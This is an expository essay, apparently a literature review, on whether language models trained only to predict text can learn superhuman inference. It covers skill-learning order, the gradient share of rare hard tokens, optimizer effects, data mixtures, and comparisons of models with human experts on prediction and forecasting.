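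An arithmetic experiment separates difficulty from frequency more clearly. The researchers trained a small network on expressions of ten lengths, all equally common, and it still learned the shortest first and the longest last.

Knowing when a model learns each token can also help speed up training. In one test, the researchers used a trial run to find passages with many tokens that a model would learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They trained a model on more of these passages during that period, and its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. Adjusting the mixture continually throughout training gave a speed-up of about 12%.

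In the arithmetic task, examples had little effect until the network was close to learning them. The researchers took examples that an earlier run had never learned, gave them random wrong answers, and made them 5% of the training data. Over the next 10,000 steps, the network learned almost exactly as well as it did with correct data. Adding examples that the network was about to learn let it reach a target 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. If language models behave similarly, a token that requires an inference far beyond a model's current ability adds little more to its training than noise does.

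### Rare skills may only have to wait their turn

The quantization model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is used. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that this can greatly overstate how much longer rarer skills take to learn. They trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and its rapid progress began just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

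Their explanation depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient, so a skill ten times rarer gets steps a tenth the size. Researchers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. An extreme version uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight the same distance. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned that skill, the skill's gradient almost vanishes, and a rarer skill can determine the signs and get full-size steps.

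In the simplified Domino model, each skill takes the same time to learn once its turn comes, so the nth skill is finished at a time proportional to n. In the quantization model, this time is proportional to n^(α+1). With α = 0.34, the millionth skill is finished 1,000 times later than the thousandth in the Domino model and about 10,000 times later in the quantization model.

The two models also predict different scaling exponents. With α = 0.34, the excess loss should be proportional to the amount of training text raised to the power −0.34 in the Domino model and −0.25 in the quantization model. The corrected Chinchilla fit gives −0.37, which favours the Domino model. But Liu, Liu and colleagues don't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. In their tests on parity puzzles with the best Adam settings, the results fell between the two predictions.

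The Domino model leaves out noise, which matters most for very rare skills. A more detailed version gives

speed of learning skill i = η × p_i u_i / (sum of p_j u_j over all skills + N₀)

where u_i is how much of the skill the network still lacks, η is the maximum speed, and N₀ represents the part of each step lost to noise. If N₀ is tiny and the network has learned everything else, even a very rare skill gets nearly full speed. If N₀ is much larger than p_i, the speed is proportional to frequency again. A skill needed once in a billion tokens is missing from about 999 in every 1,000 batches of a million tokens, so noise from other tokens would probably slow its learning considerably.

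### Skills built from other skills

Some skills are much easier to learn after others. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three parity tasks that appeared equally often. Two used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits. The network began to improve rapidly on the four-bit task just after it had learned both two-bit tasks. When the third task used four unrelated bits instead, the network learned it much later.

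In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a far stronger effect with a parity task on 16 bits. None of 40 networks trained on the task alone learned it within 2 billion examples. The researchers then trained another 40 on a mixture that also included four simpler tasks, each covering four of the bits. Of these networks, 27 learned the 16-bit task, typically within 200 million examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the mixture. The simpler tasks let the network combine four answers instead of searching for 16 bits at once. The researchers call the 16-bit task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects.

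Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and prerequisites in one formula:

time to learn a skill ∝ κ / p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, including those that need it only as part of a larger task, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, learning to compute x⁸ directly may be difficult, but a network that can square numbers only has to learn to square three times in a row.

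The formula also gives a possible reason for the power law in skill frequencies. Simple skills can combine in many ways, so there are far more specialized skills than basic ones, but each specialized skill is needed less often to predict text. If frequency falls at the right rate as the number of skills grows, skill frequencies follow the power law that the quantization model assumes.

Minniti and colleagues tested the formula mainly on parity tasks. When the tasks were independent and equally complex, networks tended to learn the more common ones first (rank correlation −0.80 between frequency and learning time). When some tasks were composites of simpler ones, networks learned the simpler tasks first if the composites were 1.1 times as common, but mostly learned the composites first if they were five times as common. A network that sees enough examples of a composite task may learn it directly,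 without learning the parts. The researchers haven't tested the theory on natural language or large language models.

There is some evidence that different language models learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at many points in training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 combinations, such as doing this and then writing the result in capitals. The orders in which the models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

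The models learned most combinations after their parts. But this doesn't prove that they built the combinations from those parts, because a combination is harder to get right in any case. The order was also consistent only when the threshold was a fixed accuracy, not a fraction of each model's best score.

The loss may not show a network's progress on prerequisites. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. On several tasks the loss barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. Before the fall, the networks had already begun to compute useful intermediate results, such as the carries in addition. Erasing the carries from a network that had learned 16-bit addition raised its loss from almost zero to 0.03. The networks did not strictly follow the order of steps in the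 standard algorithms, and they learned some results at the same time as others that depend on them.

### Rare skills with common parts

A skill's frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to when a model will learn it. Suppose one token in a billion requires a certain inference. If a network with no relevant skills needs 100,000 examples to learn it, the network would have to read 100 trillion tokens. If the network already has the component skills and needs only 100 examples to learn how to combine them, it would have to read 100 billion. In the formula, making a skill 1,000 times easier to learn has the same effect as making it 1,000 times more common.

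This could help with some kinds of superhuman inference. A theory of the unknown disease might combine knowledge of bats, infections and the immune system with ordinary reasoning about causes. Many authors write about each of these, so a model could learn them separately from common text even if no author has combined them. To learn to combine them, the model would still need some examples in which doing so improves its prediction.

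Models get no such help with other inferences. The factoring examples used by Papadopoulos and colleagues omitted all the intermediate steps, and designers of good encryption try to ensure that no easier skill gets an attacker partway to breaking it.

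## How much of the gradient comes from rare tokens that need hard inference?

A token's lasting effect on the weights depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Loss is a poor measure of that distance, since a noise token can have high loss even when the distance is zero.

### The gradient of one token

The last step of a network turns a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

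q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

When token c comes next, the loss is −log q_c, which equals −z_c + log Σ exp(z_j). Raising the score z_i slightly changes the second term at the rate q_i. The first term contributes −1 for the token that came next and nothing for the others. Therefore

gradient with respect to the scores = q − y

where y has a 1 for the token that came next and a 0 for every other token. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, describes what this means for a rare token. Its score gets a tiny push down on most steps and a large push up on the few steps when it comes next.

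Backpropagation multiplies q − y by a table, J, of how much each weight affects each score. J depends on the context and the current weights, but not on which token comes next. Averaging over all the tokens that could follow the context replaces y with the true distribution p:

average gradient for a context = Jᵀ(q − p)

If the model already predicts a fair coin correctly, q equals p and the average gradient is zero. The gradient on the score for "heads" is −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. In the sum "17 + 26 = 43", a weak model that gives "43" a probability of 0.25 gets a gradient of −0.75 on that score every time. If the weights stayed fixed for 10,000 examples of each, the gradients for "heads" would typically add up to about +50 or −50, and those for "43" would add up to −7,500.

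A correctly predicted noise token therefore adds variance to the update but doesn't change its mean. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the squared size of the gradient into a part that comes from the error q − p and a noise part that includes p(1 − p)/B, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. Only the noise part shrinks as batches grow, and pretraining batches typically have between 100,000 and 10 million tokens.

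The cancellation only happens on text the model has not seen before. If a model trains on the same match report four times, the result is the same each time, so memorizing it lowers the training loss.

### Share of loss and share of gradient

If the corrected Chinchilla fit is right, all of Chinchilla's expected gradient comes from the reducible loss, which is 0.16 nats per token, or 8% of the total. Even within this part, the gradient isn't proportional to the loss. When the context determines the next token, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives the token, so it can't exceed 1 however large the loss.

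| Probability of the right token | Loss in nats | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Between the last two rows, the loss more than triples but the push grows by only a third. A very badly predicted token therefore produces less gradient per nat of loss than a slightly mispredicted one, at least with respect to the scores.

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* shows that the 2,500 most frequent words in FineWeb-Edu make up about 74% of the text and account for nearly 75% of the total loss. The 20,000 rarest words each have an average loss above 11 nats, but they occur so seldom that they add little to the total.

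These figures include irreducible loss, so they aren't shares of the gradient. They also measure how rare a word is, not how hard it is to infer. An unusual surname is easy to predict if it appeared in the previous sentence, while a difficult diagnosis may end in a common word such as "fever".

### A rough estimate

To estimate how much tokens that need superhuman inference contribute, one needs to know how common they are and how much loss better inference could remove from each. Dividing by the average reducible loss gives their share:

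share of reducible loss = (fraction of tokens × nats removable from each) / reducible loss per token

Nobody has measured the first two quantities, so the numbers below are only illustrative. The reducible loss is Chinchilla's 0.16 nats per token. The smaller gain, 0.37 nats, is how much a correct theory of the unknown disease would reduce the loss on each prediction of fever in the earlier example.

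| Fraction of tokens | Removable loss on each | Average over all tokens | Share of reducible loss | Number in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 nats | 0.002 nats | 1% | 15 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 nats | 0.0002 nats | 0.1% | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 nats | 0.00004 nats | 0.02% | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 nats | 0.000002 nats | 0.001% | 15 million |

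In the second row, about 0.1% of what the model could still learn would require superhuman inference, and the rest would be facts, style, grammar and reasoning that people can already do.

The share of the gradient could be somewhat lower or higher. If the context determines each hard token, a loss of 2 nats means that the model puts 0.86 of its probability on wrong tokens. If the reducible loss on the other tokens is spread evenly, at 0.16 nats each, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model misplaces at most 0.28 of its probability on each of them, so the hard tokens account for at least 0.03% of all misplaced probability. If the other reducible loss instead comes from one token in fifty, at 8 nats each, the hard tokens account for about 0.4%.

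The share from hard tokens also grows as a model learns the easier material, because the rest of its reducible loss shrinks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has about 0.08 nats of reducible loss per token by the central estimate, half of Chinchilla's. If it had made no progress on the same hard tokens, they would make up 0.25% of its reducible loss.

These figures measure only the size of gradients, but their direction also matters, because gradients from different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. The reasoning that helps with a superhuman inference probably also helps with many ordinary ones, in which case ordinary tokens help train it too. The estimate leaves out this indirect contribution, which could be much larger than the direct one.

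### Noise and limited capacity

The 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. If 1 token in 10,000 were hard, each batch would contain about 400 hard tokens. If these were divided equally among 1,000 kinds of inference, any one kind would be missing from about two thirds of the batches. All 4 million tokens would still add noise to every update.

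This slows learning but doesn't necessarily prevent it. Consistent pushes add up in proportion to the number of examples, while random pushes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. Olmo 3's main pretraining mixture has 5.9 trillion tokens, so each of the 1,000 kinds would still occur about 590,000 times. Whether that is enough depends on how many examples the model needs to learn the inference.

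Hard tokens also compete with easier ones for capacity in the network. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* reports that the average loss on frequent words fell from 3.01 nats in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights to 2.55 in the one with 7 billion, while the loss on rare words fell only from 4.99 to 4.93. The larger OLMo 2 model showed the same pattern, with the loss falling from 2.60 to 2.20 on frequent words and from 4.27 to 4.19 on rare ones. So most of the extra capacity went to frequent words. If the same is true of rare inferences, making a model several times larger may improve them little, though these results don't test inference.

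### The dilution argument

*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, an online essay, takes this competition much further, arguing that prediction makes a model learn every pattern in its data and that most patterns are worthless. A model trained on all recorded chess games would learn to play both well and badly, to imitate each player's style and to follow the opening fashions of each decade. The records take up several gigabytes, while the chess engine Stockfish fits in 3 or 4 megabytes. The essay concludes that the data contain at least 1,000 times as much information as a winning strategy does, and that the ratio must be much higher for messier data.

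This ratio overstates the problem. Many of those gigabytes record choices that the position and earlier moves don't determine. These noise tokens add nothing to the average gradient once the model predicts their probabilities correctly, and training on each game only once creates no lasting pressure to store them. Only patterns that can improve predictions of new games compete with chess skill for the model's capacity. Those patterns include players' habits and opening fashions, but also a good deal of chess itself, because a grandmaster's moves are hard to predict without some grasp of which moves are good.

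The essay also contrasts a model with a seven-year-old, who learns from an addition problem but ignores a calculus problem. Gradient descent may also ignore problems that are far too difficult, as it did in Wang's arithmetic experiment.

A commenter replied that models have far more data and computing power than people, so even a learning method hundreds of times weaker than a person's could produce more knowledge. The essayist accepted that enough of both could make up for the inefficiency, but suspected that this would be very difficult. Dilution means that learning superhuman inference by prediction takes more data and computing power. It doesn't reverse the gradient or support the essay's stronger conclusion that general models trained this way can never become superintelligent.

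### Many examples, and more of them late in training

A small share of a very large training run can be a large number of examples. If 1 in 10,000 tokens is hard, a run of 15 trillion tokens contains 1.5 billion hard ones. That would be enough to learn 15,000 kinds of inference that take 100,000 examples each, or 15 million kinds that take 100 each.

Rare tokens that need hard inference probably cluster in mathematics and code, where earlier lines determine much of what follows. Developers can therefore make these tokens more common by raising the share of mathematics and code in the training data, which they often do near the end of pretraining, in a stage called mid-training or annealing.

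OLMo 2 is a well-documented example. Its main mixture, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces, has 3.90 trillion tokens, of which 2.1% are code from StarCoder and 0.3% are mathematical proofs and code from Algebraic Stack. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a dedicated mathematics mix made up 20.8% of the 50 billion tokens in the smallest late-stage mixture. Its share was 17.5% and 10.8% in two larger late-stage mixtures, even though the developers used the mathematics data twice in one and four times in the other. The mathematics mix has 10.7 billion tokens, 0.3% as many as the main mixture, so it greatly changes the last updates while adding little to the total number of examples.

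More recent models put even more weight on such text:

- In *ZGCM-1* (2026), code and mathematics each make up close to 20% of the text throughout mid-training.
- The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of about 60 billion tokens, with 40% logic and reasoning, 30% coding and records of AI agents at work, and 30% general chat.
- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a much larger final phase, with about 1.03 trillion tokens of code and 330 billion of mathematics. The developers dropped the lower-quality web text from this phase entirely.

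If all the hard tokens were in mathematics and the share of mathematics in the text rose tenfold, the frequency of hard tokens would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Their share of the reducible loss would rise from about 0.1% to about 1% if the average reducible loss stayed the same.

However, most of this extra text probably needs only human-level reasoning. Laguna's reasoning data, for example, consist of worked solutions that include the thinking. When a text gives every step, each token requires only a short inference from the one before, so it is easier to predict than a bare answer. Such text is good for teaching a model to reason in steps, but predicting it may seldom require an inference that no author could make.

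Adding reasoning text also helps only up to a point. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained a one-layer network on an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations between them. Some examples gave a single fact and others chained several facts. The researchers tested the network on chains that included facts that had appeared only singly in training. A mixture of the two kinds worked better than either alone, and the best mixture generally had a larger proportion of single facts when the chains were longer.

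### Optimizers and rare tokens

The average gradient isn't the update itself, because the optimizer rescales it first. In plain gradient descent, a rare token's influence is proportional to its frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a problem in which each class of example has its own weight, w_k, and the best value of that weight is zero. If class k has frequency π_k and the step size is α, then after t steps

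w_k = (1 − α π_k)^t × starting value

The step size can't be much larger than 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common class, or training on that class becomes unstable. With a step size of 1/π₁, the most common class has no error left after one step, while a class 1,000 times rarer still has 37% of its error after 1,000 steps. With sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, the calculation no longer depends on class frequency.

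The researchers saw the same difference when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all of them. They found the same gap with images. They added about 10,000 rare classes to a dataset of handwritten digits by stamping barcodes on copies of the images, with five examples of each new class. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. This happened even when every step used the whole dataset, so sampling noise can't be the cause.

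Word frequencies make the problem especially bad. Under the simplest form of Zipf's law, the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large part of the text. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how long a simple model takes to learn which word follows which. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows with its square root, which makes sign descent about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. Their predictions agreed with tests on real web text. Sign descent loses this advantage when frequencies fall off much faster than Zipf's law.

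Glentis and colleagues found that plain gradient descent can do much better than these results suggest. On a model with 1 billion weights, its final loss was 57% higher than Adam's. Limiting unusually large updates, including those for the scores of common tokens, let them raise the step size from 0.5 to 300, and the gap shrank to 3.5%. This fits part of the earlier explanation, since common tokens had been forcing the step size down for everything else.

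Adam is itself biased against very rare tokens. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which is largest just after a rare token appears, so it shrinks the updates that raise the token's probability more than the updates that lower it. Kar proved that, in a simplified model, such a token can settle at a probability below its true frequency. With typical settings and batches of 4 million tokens, the effect becomes substantial only for tokens that occur less than about once in 80 million tokens, so it matters little for most of a vocabulary in pretraining.

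Adam's benefit is less clear for rare inferences than for rare words. A rare word has its own weights in the last layer, and Adam can enlarge the steps for those weights. An inference that ends in a common word may share all its weights with common skills, whose larger gradients then determine how Adam scales the steps. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam could also help with rare rules needed to understand a paragraph, if particular weights in the middle layers represent those rules, but they didn't test this.

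Muon, a newer optimizer, may suit such cases better because it rescales directions of change instead of single weights. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix, splits it into independent directions, and gives every direction the same size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found that Muon and Adam learned common facts about equally well, but Muon learned rare facts better. A language model with 160 million weights reached a loss of 3.57 nats after 10,000 steps with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. A rare inference could benefit in the same way if its gradient has its own direction that stands out from the noise. However, Muon also enlarges directions that contain only noise, and these experiments tested recall of rare facts, which are much easier to learn from a few examples than a new way of reasoning.

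## Have models trained only to predict text surpassed people at inference?

Tokens that need superhuman inference may supply only a small share of the gradient, but over trillions of tokens of training they could still have had an effect that tests of trained models might reveal. A model can surpass people by predicting the next token better than readers do, forecasting the outcome of an experiment better than experts do, or reasoning better than anyone whose text it learned from. Models passed readers at next-token prediction years ago, while they were still poor at reasoning.

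### Guessing the next token

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people guess the next token in random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After each guess, a website revealed the right token and asked for the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses in total. Some of the people were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rest came from a Facebook group.

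The players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same text. GPT-3 Ada, a version with about 350 million weights, did better than every player. In a revised 2024 paper, Shlegeris and colleagues report the same for GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million weights.

This game counts only the top guess, whereas training rewards good probabilities. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the researchers asked another 54 people for relative odds. These players read up to 120 tokens of text and saw two candidates, the token that really came next and one that the small model GPT-2 had generated. They then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. If r(x) is how many times likelier a person thinks token x is than the true token, the person's probability for the true token is

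h = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The researchers estimated the sum from about ten candidates per passage, correcting for how often GPT-2 would generate each one.

According to *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first reported the experiments, people had a higher perplexity than every model tested, including a network with only two layers. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game, because some players found the scoring confusing and a few overconfident answers can raise perplexity a lot. However, the method also tends to understate the loss of a predictor that differs greatly from GPT-2, which favours people.

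Cover and King's older betting experiment gives a rough check. Its result of 1.3 bits per letter is equivalent to a per-token perplexity of about 58, assuming 4.5 characters per token. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, but on a different mixture of text.

Commenters on the blog post objected that the players had hardly practised. One pointed out that people who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with players who spent years on the game and were the best of a large population. Another argued that the brain probably predicts words very well while reading, but that people can't consciously access those predictions to play an unfamiliar game.

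Shlegeris and colleagues reported that practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, about the same as everyone else. The researchers accepted that some people might beat small models with enough practice, but thought it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. Five hours is still a tiny amount of training compared with a Go player's, and neither experiment can measure predictions the brain makes unconsciously.

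A more specific problem is that players had to guess tokens, which are often fragments of words. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably, though this also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, later called the first results "slightly overstated" and was no longer sure how the smallest GPT-2 compares with people. He remained confident that people predict worse than even the smallest models used in practice to generate text, such as one with 1.6 billion weights.

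Hang and colleagues' results on school word problems showed that models of about that size can be very weak reasoners. Such a model can still predict text better than people because much of the task has little to do with reasoning. A predictor has to weigh all the likely ways to continue a sentence, including those that differ in wording but not in meaning, while a writer needs only one sensible continuation.

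Models also predict text better than people because they remember more facts. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* cites studies of reading times which suggest that models predict names such as "Tupelo", Elvis Presley's birthplace, much better than readers do. A child has typically heard at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3's training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. A loss far below any person's is therefore not evidence of superhuman inference.

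### Picking the real result

Forecasting the results of experiments, one of Yudkowsky's examples, depends less on wording. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, created BrainBench, a test in which the task is to tell a real abstract from an altered version. It uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in each abstract but kept the background and methods the same. They might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions.

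The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. BrainBench therefore directly tests what a base model has learned, because the model doesn't need to follow instructions or answer questions.

The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Random guessing would score 50%. Keeping only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each abstract raised the human score to 66.2%. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained further for conversation, so the extra training can't explain the models' lead.

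Luo and colleagues checked in three ways whether the models had simply memorized the abstracts:

- They compared each model's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program did on the same text. Text that is hard to compress but easy for the model has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the abstracts did not. But scientific articles known to be in some models' training data didn't show it either, so this check could miss text that a model had read only once.
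- The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand, than on later ones.
- They trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. It also beat the experts, which is the strongest evidence against memorization.

The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the changed result, so they must have been relating the result to the rest of the abstract. Odd phrasing within the edited sentences can't be the main explanation for their performance.

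This is a kind of inference, but it doesn't seem to require deep reasoning. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers matched or exceeded the experts, and models that read all their text backward did about as well as those that read it forward. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) had already reported good scores for backward models, though the later paper corrected errors in that experiment. Luo and colleagues suspect that forecasting in neuroscience depends on many noisy signals from across the field, in which case reasoning step by step would add little. Models and people also differed in which abstracts were difficult for them, with an average rank correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models.

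The human score is an average over individuals, so it doesn't show how well a group of neuroscientists would do by voting, or how well one would do with a library and plenty of time. No person can read the whole neuroscience literature, and a model trained on much more of it could outscore people by recognizing which results are typical.

Training also rewards this skill only slightly. A forecaster who is right 81.4% of the time, and is equally confident every time, has a loss of 0.48 nats on a choice between two results. At 63.4% accuracy, the loss is 0.66 nats. If a 300-token abstract contains one such choice, the difference of 0.18 nats averages about 0.0006 nats per token.

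Later comparisons in other fields have been less favourable to models. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two AI research ideas had worked better. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *Edustories* (2026) covers case studies from school classrooms.

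| Study | Task | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Pick the real result from two versions | 81% on average | 63% |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the more successful of two research ideas | 64% after special training | 49% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Predict the result of an experiment | 14–26% | About 20% |
| *Edustories* | Predict how a classroom case turned out | 46–58% | 57–64% |

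Wen and colleagues' system beat the experts only after training on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas labelled with the winner, and it could also look up older papers. Before this training, the underlying model, GPT-4.1, scored about 52% on the full test set, close to chance. The comparison with people covered only 45 pairs. The system was right on 29 and a majority vote of five experts on 22. The best experts on each topic were right on 27 in total, but this overstates their ability because they were chosen by their scores on the same questions.

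In Sehwag and colleagues' test, some models scored higher than the experts, but the experts were much better at judging which results could be predicted. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are about a year old, so the result is out of date as a measure of the best models. These models also had a good deal of training after pretraining, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models.

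BrainBench may favour models because they only have to recognize the right result. Many SciPredict questions require a number or a written answer, and the models generally did worse on these than on multiple-choice questions. The studies also used different models and fields, so the question format may not fully explain the difference in their results.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

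A model can surpass everyone it learned from without having any insight they lacked. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 50 million weights to predict the text of human chess games from the website Lichess, without ever showing them a board or the rules. Each network learned only from games between players whose rating, a measure of playing strength, was below a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

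They played this well only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how a network turns its probabilities into moves. A network that gives a move the probability q plays it with a probability proportional to q^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with probability q, its estimate of how often the players in its data would choose that move. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

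Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, a perfect predictor can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. Suppose each of k players is equally likely to have made the move in any position. The predictor then learns the average of their choices, so its expected reward is also an average:

reward of predictor = (1/k) × (sum of the players' rewards) ≤ reward of the best player

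A low temperature turns this average into something like a majority vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise blunder, each with a different move. The predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, although each player usually blunders. If all three made the same blunder, the predictor would give it 60% and play it every time.

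The gain therefore depends on the players making different mistakes, so that the most common choice is better than the best player's average choice. In theory, the network can also combine what the players know if each plays well in some positions and randomly in others.

The experiments broadly fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature of the network trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if it was avoiding occasional blunders. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' games are less varied, and moves in common positions did vary less in the 1500 dataset. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since the experiments covered only three rating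 limits.

Training on prediction doesn't directly reward this stronger play. In the three-player example, the predictor gets its lowest loss by assigning 60% probability to the blunders. Putting nearly all its probability on the best move would make its loss much higher. The improvement appears only when someone lowers the temperature after training.

The resulting play is also far from superhuman. The network with the limit of 1000 would still be expected to lose more games than it won against Stockfish's weakest setting. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions a human expert couldn't find.

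BrainBench goes further than this, because the models identified results that individual experts could not, and averaging out errors in the published papers wouldn't be enough to predict a new experiment. It is good evidence that base models can combine findings from more papers than a person could read, but much weaker evidence that they can reason in ways no author could, especially since GPT-2 models also do well on it.

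In an experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a model worked out the missing bits of random strings, which the source of its data never had to infer. This is still the clearest example of a predictor making inferences that its source didn't have to make, but it is artificial. Language models have also produced new mathematical results, but those models had reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so their proofs don't show what prediction alone can achieve.

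## Do small drops in loss bring large gains in ability?

A small drop in average loss can bring a large gain in ability. Better prediction could therefore still improve DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base considerably, even though, by the central estimate, only about 5% of its loss on recent web pages is reducible. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the last part of the loss is the most valuable, because removing it takes the most intelligence.

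### Why the last bits might be the deepest

Early in training, a model can lower its loss a great deal by learning which words are common, then how to spell and form sentences, then facts that many pages repeat. Once it has learned these, the remaining reducible loss is on text that takes more than this to predict well, such as a passage where the next word depends on what each person knows or on whether an argument works.

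Gwern describes a large network as many small models that compete to predict the text. Those that memorize or rely on superficial patterns are the easiest to learn and do best at first. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space needed for a general method of addition. But the web contains many more sums than that, and memorizing each new one takes more space, while the general method handles it with no extra space. With enough text, the general method takes less space than memorization to lower the loss by the same amount, and the network may switch to it abruptly.

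The essay compares this with differences between people. Nearly everyone can lift a cup or walk downstairs, and such actions make up most of what people do. People differ more in how they handle rare, unfamiliar decisions, and one bad decision can put someone in prison. A slight improvement in the average quality of decisions could therefore matter enormously if it comes from better choices in those rare cases.

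Gwern also estimated that people predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and that the gap between a model's loss and that figure would account for everything the model still lacked. This benchmark hasn't held up well. The source of the estimate is unclear, and the bettors in Cover and King's study did worse, at about 1.3 bits per character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has reached 0.48 bits per byte on web pages, although that is different text. Small models also became better than people at predicting text while still being poor at reasoning.

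### Rare is not the same as deep

The argument shows that what remains to be learned late in training is rare or difficult, but not that it requires reasoning. The population of a village, the house style of a local newspaper and one programmer's way of naming variables are all rare, and learning any of them lowers the loss. In Dębowski's Santa Fe process, all of the reducible loss comes from facts that nobody could infer. In Wang's training runs, models learned worked reasoning later than ordinary prose, which supports Gwern on the order of learning, but the typical drop in loss was no larger on reasoning text than on other text.

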